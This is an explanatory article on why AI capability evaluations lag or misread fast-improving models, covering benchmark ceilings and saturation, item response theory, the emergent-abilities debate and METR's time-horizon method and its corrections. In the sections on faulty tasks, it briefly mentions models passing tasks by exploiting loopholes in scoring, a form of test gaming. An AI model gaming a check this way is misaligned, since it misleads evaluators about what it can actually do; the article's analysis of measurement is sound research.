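# Lag in evaluations of rapidly improving AI models

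## What it means for a capability evaluation to lag

AI capability evaluations test what AI models can do. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running chart from the non-profit evaluator METR, rates models by the length of the tasks they can finish. On 8 May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It has since added far longer tasks, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), but when METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, they still described capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

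Developers, governments and outside researchers rely on capability evaluations to judge how fast AI is improving and which models need stronger safeguards. If models improve quickly, the results can fall behind what the models can do. How far depends on how each test works.

### Benchmarks, set-ups and scales

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them, and the score is usually the percentage correct. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a typical benchmark, with questions on subjects such as history, law and astronomy. When it appeared in 2020, the best model, GPT-3, scored 43.9%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%. They can hardly score higher, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. That limit is the benchmark's ceiling, the highest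 level it can measure. A ceiling can come from the maximum score, from faulty questions, or from the difficulty of the hardest tasks, which was METR's problem. A benchmark is saturated once the best models score so close to its ceiling that they are statistically indistinguishable.

*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that a score is an inference that depends on some idea of what being capable means, which evaluators seldom state. People usually treat the score as a direct measurement instead. Here, capability means what a model can do on a stated kind of task under the best set-up reasonably available. Nobody observes capability directly, and the measured level is the number an evaluation reports.

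The "best set-up" matters because a language model on its own only produces text. To repair a program or run an experiment, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and runs it through a task step by step. Elicitation is the broader work of getting a model to show what it can do, through prompts, tools, a computing budget and sometimes further training. Poor elicitation leaves the measured level below the model's capability, sometimes for trivial reasons. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system able to do a task may fail it because it meets a CAPTCHA or hits a rate limit. The paper also observes that large benchmarks report average performance, while finding out what a model can do requires looking at its best performance.

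Scores from different benchmarks are not directly comparable, and percentages cannot exceed 100, so researchers often convert them to a latent scale, an unbounded scale of capability that a statistical model infers from bounded test scores. The usual method is item response theory, which comes from educational testing. A simple version gives the probability that a model gets item *i* right as σ(*a*ᵢθ − *b*ᵢ), where θ is the model's ability on the latent scale, *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two models with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates if they missed different items. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, is a latent scale that combines scores from many benchmarks.

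METR's chart plots each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model is expected to complete with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks, times them, and fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. GPT-5's time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. This figure reflects the difficulty of the tasks the model can complete, and the model itself usually works several times faster than the human.

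### Three errors that look alike

An evaluation under-reads when it reports a level or gain smaller than the true one. Lag is the part of a shortfall in the measured level that arises because capability has changed and the evaluation does not yet reflect the change. It can be expressed in points on a scale or in months. An evaluation lags when a new model is too capable for its tasks to measure, but it under-reads without lagging if a CAPTCHA stops old and new models alike.

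Discussions of evaluation lag often conflate underestimating capability, underestimating gains in capability, and getting a correct measurement late. To distinguish them, suppose capability rises by 10 points a quarter for two quarters and by 15 points a quarter after that.

| Quarter | Capability | Reading with a constant shortfall of 8 | Reading with a growing shortfall | Correct reading, one quarter late |
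|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 92 | 92 | – |
| 1 | 110 | 102 | 102 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 112 | 112 | 110 |
| 3 | 135 | 127 | 122 | 120 |
| 4 | 150 | 142 | 132 | 135 |
| 5 | 165 | 157 | 142 | 150 |

With a constant shortfall, the measured levels are wrong but the gains between quarters are still correct. Measured growth rises from 10 to 15 points in the right quarter, so the shortfall doesn't matter to someone who cares only about the pace of progress. With a growing shortfall (8 points up to quarter 2, then 13, 18 and 23), the measured gain is 10 points in every quarter. The measured scores rise in a smooth, straight line that shows neither the acceleration nor any sign of a measurement problem.

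If *C* is capability, *M* the measured level and *s* the shortfall, then *M* = *C* − *s*. The change in *M* over a quarter equals the change in *C* minus the change in *s*, so the shortfall distorts a measured gain only if it changes. It hides an acceleration completely when it starts to widen each quarter by the same amount that the quarterly gain in capability has risen, which is 5 points in the table.

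The late readings are all correct for the models that the evaluator tested. An analyst who dates them by publication sees the speed-up a quarter after it happened, while one who dates them by the model's release gets the true history with the last quarter missing. A fixed delay leaves the latest reading further below current capability as progress gets faster. In this series, the gap is 10 points before the speed-up and 15 after it. A constant gap of 8 points would equal 2.4 months of progress at the old pace but only 1.6 months at the new one, so a lag can shrink in months while it stays the same in points.

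An evaluation that understates capability shows the correct growth rate only if its error is constant in the units used to measure growth. For example, if the true time horizon doubles from 2 hours to 4, 8 and 16, an evaluation that always reports half the true figure gives 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, which preserves the doubling. An evaluation that always reports one hour too little gives 1, 3, 7 and 15 hours, which makes growth look faster than it was, even though every figure is too low.

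Both sorts of error occur in practice. When METR (2026) moved to a new task suite in January, the doubling time over the whole record stayed at 196 days, although the three earliest models kept their old readings. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had distorted the trend. The mistake involved regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve away from extreme values. METR (2026) explained in a post on its modelling assumptions that the correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and older models' by less, which means that both the levels and the growth had been too high.

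### From the model to the published number

Lag can arise at any stage between obtaining a model and publishing a result. The model tested may already be out of date, because evaluators test the versions they can access, and the developer may already be using a stronger one internally.

METR then sets up the evaluation by trying each new model on a small development set, choosing a scaffold and fixing spurious failures before the main test. A scaffold or computing budget that suited last year's models may hold back this year's.

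The tasks can lag because their writers had weaker models in mind, and writing and checking harder ones takes time and money. METR normally runs each task six times, for roughly 1,000 runs in all, but more runs can't make up for a lack of hard tasks.

The scoring rule, which turns each run into a mark, can misjudge a new way of working if its designers tuned it on older models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could estimate a model's ability by reading how it had solved tasks that were already easy for the best earlier models. Comparing pairs of solutions cut the prediction error to about a fifth of the error from scores alone. But judges from late 2024 had learned what a strong answer looked like from older types of model, and they underestimated the first reasoning models, which arrived in early 2025 and work through long intermediate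 steps before answering.

The estimator, the statistical procedure that turns scores into a capability level, lags when it gives old results too much weight or assumes that new models follow the pattern of old ones. It can also overestimate capability, as happened with METR's regularization mistake.

Publication adds a final delay, so a correct result can be out of date by the time anyone reads it. METR says that one evaluation takes one to two weeks of work or more, and that the gap before publication can be significant. It warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

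### A fixed model and a moving frontier

When a released model's weights no longer change, its evaluations measure something that stays the same, as long as the evaluator also keeps the set-up fixed. Jo and Wilson trace nearly all current benchmark practice to classical test theory, which writes a score as φ = θ + ε, where θ is the true score and ε is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. As the test is repeated, the average score approaches θ. This is reasonable to hope for with a fixed model, but Jo and Wilson add that phrasing, settings and context shift AI scores systematically, and averaging does not remove those shifts.

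A chat assistant's capability can change while its name stays the same, because the company can swap the model behind it. The frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence at a given date, also changes. A quantity is nonstationary if its underlying level or rate of growth changes during measurement, and using more data can make the estimate of such a quantity worse. In the table, capability averages 142.5 over the last four quarters, but the current figure is 165. Each reading is correct, so the shortfall comes entirely from treating old results as evidence about the present. Jo and Wilson mention statistical models from education, such as Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, that treat ability as changing over time, but ordinary benchmark reports use simple averages.

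Anyone tracking the frontier also has to say whether it includes unreleased models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, keeps its own version of the ECI. Its documentation for the model Haiku 5.5 put the company's recent progress at 1.7 times the earlier rate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal work, estimated 1.9 times for the period since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed its higher figure to the inclusion of newer models that Anthropic had not released, though the difference is small relative to the uncertainty. Outsiders can do little to check the choice of which models to count, because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at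 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

In that calculation, October 2025 is a breakpoint, a date when the slope or level of a trend changes. A growing shortfall in an evaluation can hide a breakpoint. Changing the evaluation's tasks or set-up partway through can make one appear when the trend in capability hasn't changed.

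### Fast on which scale?

The table is based on the assumption that a point near the top is worth the same as a point near the bottom. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI justifies that assumption. A claim about the size or speed of improvement needs an interval scale, on which each additional unit means the same amount of "better", just as each additional degree Celsius means the same amount of "hotter". Without one, stretching the upper part of a scale turns steady progress into acceleration, and squeezing it does the reverse, without changing the order of the models. This problem arises in practice, since Epoch AI found acceleration on three of the four measures it compared but not on the fourth. A claim that an evaluation understated a fast gain therefore needs to specify the scale on which the gain was fast.

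### Is the error always in the same direction?

Benchmark ceilings, outdated scaffolds, judges that learned from older models and slow publication all make evaluations underestimate capability, and these problems get worse as models improve faster. But other factors also affect results, so a published figure for the newest models is not always a lower bound.

Kapoor and colleagues hold that benchmarks overstate and understate capability at the same time. They can overstate it because developers can train on any task precise enough to serve as a benchmark, and because test questions leak into training data. According to Infobae, METR acknowledged that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. METR's November update also included work that is hard to check. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of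 them useful, Newsroom America reported. Strong scores on coding tasks would have predicted that result poorly.

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Evaluations that underestimate models' capabilities push policymakers towards waiting, while overestimates push them towards acting on abilities that models lack. It therefore matters whether evaluations systematically underestimate capabilities or whether the direction of the error depends on the evaluation. Evidence of a systematic lag would have to show that evaluations with quite different designs all give underestimates, and that these fall further short when progress speeds up.

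## Percentage scores near their ceiling and floor

A percentage score has to fit between 0 and 100, while capability on a latent scale has no such ends, so equal gains in capability can't all produce equal gains in score. A stripped-down version of the item response formula shows how far the gains shrink. For a model with capability *C* and a question of difficulty *D*, the probability of a right answer is

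*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*C* − *D*)))

Suppose every question on a benchmark is equally hard and each new model is one unit more capable than the last. As *C* − *D* goes from 0 to 1, 2, 3 and 4, the expected score goes from 50% to 73.1%, 88.1%, 95.3% and 98.2%. The first unit adds 23 points and the fourth adds 3. The slope of the curve is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and about 0.018 at 98.2%, so a small improvement raises the score about fourteen times as much at 50% as at 98.2%.

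The ceiling on percentage scores can make an acceleration look like a slowdown. If one model improves on its predecessor by one unit of log-odds, from 73.1% to 88.1%, and the next improves by two units, the score only reaches 98.2%. The improvement in log-odds has doubled, but the gain in percentage points has dropped from 15 to 10.

Sampling error makes gains near the ceiling even harder to detect. The standard error of a score on *n* independent questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). On 200 questions, the model at 95.3% gets nine or ten wrong and the model at 98.2% gets three or four. The 95% margin on the difference between them is about 3.5 points, which exceeds the 2.9-point gain, so an evaluator couldn't rule out that the two models are equally good. Reducing the margin to the size of that gain would take about 280 questions. The next unit, from 98.2% to 99.3%, would require about 730.

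Real benchmarks mix easy and hard questions, so scores rise more gradually over a wider range of capability. If half the questions have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 3, three successive one-unit gains starting from *C* = 0 each add about 15 points. The benchmark stays useful for longer but is less sensitive to any one gain than a set of questions matched to the model's level. Capability indexes that combine many benchmarks use the same principle on a larger scale.

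### Faulty questions

Some questions have the wrong answer in the key, and some programming tasks have tests that reject working programs. If the grader marks 3% of questions wrong whatever the model answers, the expected score is 0.97*p*, which can't exceed 97%. An evaluator who doesn't know about these faults might try to undo the compression by inverting the curve with *C* − *D* = ln(score / (1 − score)).

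| True level (*C* − *D*) | Expected score | Level recovered | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.4% | 1.77 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 92.4% | 2.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 96.4% | 3.27 | 1.73 |

The models improve by one unit each time, but the recovered gains are 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so steady progress again looks like a slowdown. The benchmark's ceiling also limits the latent scale, so a model's recovered level can't exceed 3.48, however capable the model is.

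Jo and Wilson describe a remedy from educational testing: statistical models that include a "slip" probability, that someone who knows the material answers wrongly, and a "guess" probability, that someone who doesn't know it answers correctly. An evaluator can treat faulty questions as slips and allow for them, but only if the evaluator knows how many there are. Near the ceiling, misjudging their share by one percentage point can shift a model's estimated capability by about one level. If the true share is 3% and the evaluator assumes 2%, a model at level 5 is estimated at 4.07. If the evaluator assumes 4%, a model at level 4 is estimated at 4.85, and a model at level 5 scores higher than the formula allows.

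Such problems are common. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) found documented quality issues in 40 of the 60 language-model benchmarks it studied, although that count includes leaked test questions and demographic imbalances as well as wrong answers. It also cites OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks. OpenAI reported that many of the tasks models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

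### The floor

The curve is symmetrical, so a model that improves from four units below a question's difficulty to three units below raises its score only from 1.8% to 4.7%. The gain is even smaller on a multiple-choice test with four options, where guessing alone earns 25% and the same improvement raises the expected score from 26.3% to 28.6%. Lucky guesses also add noise, so with 200 questions the margin of error on the difference is almost 9 points. Reducing that margin to the size of the gain would take more than 3,000 questions, compared with 280 for a one-unit gain at the top of the curve.

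A score that stays at the floor is weak evidence of whether models are improving, and researchers have misread such scores. When the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a much larger model of the same general type, later scored above chance.

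That example comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, in which Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They concluded from such cases that nobody could have predicted emergent abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. On a set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used in training), and then the score jumped at about 2 × 10²² operations. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much compute did much better.

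### Sudden abilities or all-or-nothing scoring?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness could come from the scoring rule. If a model gets each token (a word or fragment of a word) right with probability *p*, and the grader accepts only answers with all *L* tokens right, the score is roughly *p* to the power *L*. A ten-step problem shows the effect, assuming the steps are equally hard and mistakes are independent.

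| *C* − *D* for each step | Chance that a step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 26.9% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 28.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 61.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 93.5% |

From level −1 to level 0, the model becomes almost twice as likely to get a step right, but the all-or-nothing score barely changes. From level 2 to level 3, the all-or-nothing score rises by 33 points, while a score that gave credit for each correct step would rise by 7. All-or-nothing marking has an advantage near the top of the scale, because at level 4 its score can still rise by 17 points, while the step-by-step score can rise by fewer than 2.

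Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When they counted how many tokens were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict rule but added test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), criticizes another part of their analysis for setting a very strict threshold for counting a result as emergent.

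The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that small models were giving more probability to the right answer while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought this explanation was incomplete, because jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. Schaeffer and colleagues countered that multiple-choice scoring also has a threshold. On a question with two options, a model whose probability for the right one rises from 10% to 49% still scores zero, but at 51% it gets full marks. Schaeffer and colleagues also said explicitly that they weren't claiming that language models can't have emergent abilities.

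In later experiments, changing the metric didn't remove every jump. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same data and compared their test results with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. MMLU scores stayed at the guessing level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. The threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability each model assigned to the right answer.

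Even so, models may have been improving before they reached the threshold. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed multiple-choice scores through each stage of their calculation in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* On a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer was closely correlated with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After they rescaled the probabilities to cover only the listed options, as multiple-choice scoring does, the correlation was close for about 40%. A model can assign more probability to both the right answer and a tempting wrong one, so even a score without a sharp cut-off can miss gradual progress.

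The clearest evidence of real jumps comes from training the same model many times. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random starting points. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups: those that could add numbers longer than any in their training data and those that mostly couldn't. The groups remained distinct under a continuous score. The probability of success rose gradually with model size, but a graph with one model at each size shows a sudden jump when a failed run is followed by a successful one at the next size.

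Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, saw similar jumps within single training runs. In models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, the probability of the right next token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied randomly between runs, but larger models tended to jump earlier. When the researchers copied the attention patterns (which determine what earlier text the model draws on) from just after the jump into the copy saved just before it, the ability appeared early.

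Some published jumps were products of the scoring rule. Models also learn some skills abruptly, though the evidence for this comes from small models and narrow skills. A broad benchmark averages over many skills, and as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, an average can improve smoothly even if the model learns each skill suddenly. A score that rises from its floor is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump still appears with a continuous score, different prompts and a breakdown by difficulty before calling it emergence.

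### How many benchmarks are saturated?

A hard benchmark can now become useless in a few years. When GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 38.8% on its Diamond subset. By May 2026, Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described GPQA as "clearly saturated", along with many other reasoning benchmarks in science, mathematics and coding.

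Akhtar and colleagues tried to measure how widespread saturation is across 60 benchmarks, and recorded 14 properties of each, including its age, size, languages and answer format. They call a benchmark saturated only if the top models are statistically tied and score near the ceiling. If the top models tie well below the ceiling, the researchers call the benchmark stagnated, because a better kind of model might still pull ahead.

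Their saturation index is exp(−*R*²), where *R* is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. An index near 1 means the top five are almost level. On Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the top five scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an *R* of 0.30 and an index of 0.92. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 (48%) had an index of at least 0.7, which the researchers class as high or very high saturation.

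That share depends heavily on how the researchers calculated it. To stop huge benchmarks from dominating, they replaced the number of questions with its square root, so Math-500 counts as having about 22 questions. With all 500, its index would be 0.14, in their "low" band, although the gap between the top five would still be too small to pass a conventional significance test. When the researchers tried using full test sizes, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order but only 18% stayed in the same band, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the headline figure.

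The index also leaves out half of the definition, because its formula doesn't account for whether scores are near a ceiling. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score about 79%. The researchers interpret this as stagnation. The top models may have similar scores because they are about equally capable, in which case the benchmark isn't understating the ability of any of them.

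Of the benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but the trend wasn't statistically significant. In an analysis of all the properties together, age and the number of questions had the most consistent associations with saturation. The association with the number of questions is partly built into the formula, because adding questions shrinks the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers gradually optimize their models for familiar tests, though they acknowledge that their data can't establish the cause. Ordinary progress would produce the same pattern, because *C* rises while *D* stays fixed.

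Keeping the test questions secret made no detectable difference, though the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help. It probably helps little, because it can stop models from memorizing answers but doesn't make the questions harder. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, was still unsaturated after years of use. But the crowdsourced benchmarks were older on average, so the researchers say only that expert design may help. They found no meaningful difference between multiple-choice and open-ended tests.

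In slides for their conference talk, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) warn that governments often can't update official lists of benchmarks as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. They consider saturation most dangerous on benchmarks with known flaws, where high scores can create false confidence that a question about capability is settled.

### Which way the error goes

As capability rises from four units below a question's difficulty to four units above it, the score on the simple curve rises by 96 points, an average of 12 points per unit. Using that average to convert points into capability understates progress near the ceiling and floor and overstates it in between. A one-unit gain at either end would count as a quarter of a unit, and a one-unit gain just above 50% would count as nearly two.

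A large jump in the middle of the range therefore needs to be interpreted as carefully as a small one near the top. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test of handling very long inputs, on which earlier models scored below 40%. If the simple curve applied, going from 40% to 80% would take a gain of 1.8 units. The same gain would raise a score of 88% by only about 10 points.

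When models improve steadily, their scores on a fixed benchmark rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so neither the apparent acceleration nor the apparent slowdown is evidence that the pace of improvement changed. Between about 30% and 70%, scores rise at a nearly constant rate, so evaluators can compare gains fairly. But models that improve by one unit a quarter cross that range in about five months, or in half that time if they start improving twice as fast.

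## Time horizons and the shortage of long tasks

METR's time horizon covers a wider range of capability than a typical percentage score, because its tasks take humans anywhere from seconds to more than a day. It is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so it grows as models improve and has no maximum. But METR can only measure it if the model fails some of the tasks, and by early 2026 the best models were failing few of them.

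### How METR calculates a time horizon

Each task consists of instructions, a place to submit a solution and a program that marks it. One task, which takes a programmer about eight hours according to Lee, is to speed up a tool that tests trading strategies on past data. Another, which takes about 30 hours, is to fix the control algorithm of a four-wheeled robot.

A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took to complete it, so a task that took one person 2 hours and another 8 hours has a length of 4 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that a task typically gets about four human attempts. METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

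Each model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits this curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the probability that the model succeeds, *t* is the task's length in human time, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. The fit produces two numbers for each model, *h* and β. The first is the 50% time horizon, because when *t* equals *h* the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is 50%. The second is the slope, which is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success probability is *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/β), so

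80% horizon = *h* × (1/4)^(1/β)

A model with a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 1 has an 80% horizon of 1 hour. With the same 50% horizon but a slope of 0.5, the 80% horizon is 15 minutes.

The fitting procedure finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Some tasks are near-variants of each other, so METR groups them into about 80 families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. Sixteen similar tasks then count as much as four unrelated ones. METR fits each model separately, without using release dates, so older models' results can't lower a new model's estimated horizon. It then plots the horizons against release dates to produce the trend line.

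METR calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping. It repeatedly draws random samples of task families, then of tasks within those families, then of attempts at those tasks, and refits the curve each time. The 95% interval comes from the spread of the resulting horizons. It accounts for chance in which tasks are in the suite, but not for errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

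Running each task more often adds little information, because a model can usually either do a task or not. Of the sets of repeated attempts, 83% were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% that Nguyen and Fithian calculated would occur if attempts were independent. A precise estimate therefore requires many different tasks.

### No maximum, but less precision

To see what happens when a model becomes too capable for its test suite, suppose a simplified suite has only 1-hour and 16-hour tasks, and the evaluator fits METR's curve to the model's success rates at those two lengths.

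| Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | Fitted 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 25% | 3.3 hours |
| 70% | 30% | 4 hours |
| 70% | 35% | 5 hours |
| 90% | 65% | 47 hours |
| 90% | 70% | 91 hours |
| 90% | 75% | 256 hours |

The weaker model's success rate crosses 50% between the two task lengths, so a change of ten percentage points in its success rate on the long tasks changes its horizon by a factor of 1.5. The stronger model succeeds more than half the time on the longest tasks, so the evaluator has to extend the curve beyond the data to find where it crosses 50%. The same ten-point change then changes the horizon by a factor of more than five. If a model passed every attempt at every task, the calculation would have no finite answer, because a longer horizon would always fit the results slightly better.

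A percentage score shows smaller and smaller gains near its ceiling, but a time horizon can still show a large gain near the limit of its task suite. The evaluator can't tell how much of that gain is real. The estimate also depends heavily on the few hardest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

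Faulty tasks can also distort the horizon estimate. The estimate comes out too short if a scoring program rejects correct solutions, because the fit counts those rejections as real failures, and too long if a model can pass a task by exploiting a loophole. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors or the task was easy to exploit.

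### The record from 2025 to May 2026

The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and others at METR, 2025), put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, at around 50 minutes. The longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the authors thought growth might have sped up in 2024.

Time Horizon 1.1, which METR released in January 2026, expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The additional tasks made the estimates for strong models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

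The new version also shortened the recent doubling time, from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023 and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, and Opus 4.5's from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

The revision shows that the growth rate depends on the choice of tasks, but it's weak evidence that version 1.0 had missed an acceleration. Adding long tasks may have corrected an underestimate of GPT-5, but it doesn't explain why the estimate for GPT-4, which had a horizon of a few minutes, fell so far. METR's explanation is that the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things. The new estimates also mostly lie within the old confidence intervals.

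Opus 4.6 was added to the chart in February 2026. The current estimate of its time horizon is about 12 hours, twice that of GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The interval around that estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate that version 1.1 shows since 2023. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

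That comparison makes the ranking of models look more doubtful than it is. The intervals allow for a new set of tasks, but Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 faced the same ones, so some of the luck of task selection affects both. Opus 4.6 was clearly better, but it's unclear by how much. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR employee, describes the result in a way that depends less on a statistical model. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

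METR issued the notice about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The suite had a practical ceiling because METR no longer trusted the larger numbers that the formula could still produce.

### Which way do the top readings err?

In a March 2026 post, METR estimated how much the horizons would change under other reasonable modelling assumptions. The table gives the results for recent models.

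| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the mistaken regularization | Up to 20% lower | Higher |
| Using other reasonable curves | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Less affected |
| Removing the noise in task lengths | About 30% lower (range 0–60%) | About 20% higher (range 0–50%) |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, little change for most others | Lower for most |

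These corrections overlap, so the total bias is smaller than their sum.

The regularization penalized large values of β, which made every curve too shallow. METR found that this lengthened the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to shorten those of weak ones. A flattened curve pivots around the task lengths with the most data. A strong model passes most of those tasks, so its curve drops to 50% at a longer task length, while a weak model fails most of them, so its curve reaches 50% at a shorter one.

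Even without the penalty, a strong model's curve can be too shallow if the model sometimes fails easy tasks. A model with a 12-hour horizon has a 0.14% chance of failing a one-minute task if the slope is 1, but a 1.9% chance, about fourteen times as high, if the slope is 0.6. A few failures on short tasks therefore make the shallow curve fit much better, and a shallow curve gives a long 50% horizon.

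To test this, METR edited Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited record was better than the real one. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours.

METR then tried curves that are less sensitive to such failures. One capped the probability of success at 99.5%, others fell off more gradually, and some had no fixed formula. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon and raised the 80% horizon, so METR's standard fit could be too high at 50% and too low at 80% for the same model.

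Errors in the human times also inflate the highest time-horizon estimates. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the other 26. The tasks with the longest recorded times probably include many whose length METR overestimated. If a task that really takes 6 hours is listed at 20, a model that solves it gets credit for a 20-hour task.

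METR estimated the size of this effect by adding more random error to the task lengths and extrapolating the change in horizons back to zero error. The result suggested a reduction of about 30% in the best models' horizons, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. Capping task lengths at 8 hours had a smaller effect, and some models still had horizons above 8 hours. METR took this as a sign that the high horizons weren't caused by gross overestimates of the lengths of a few long tasks.

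The private-task result could be the most serious, because about 15% of the suite is public and a model that had trained on those tasks would have an unfair advantage. Excluding the public tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, five tasks in which the model has to optimize something, such as the training of a small language model. On two of these tasks, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% and 25% of attempts, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in every attempt.

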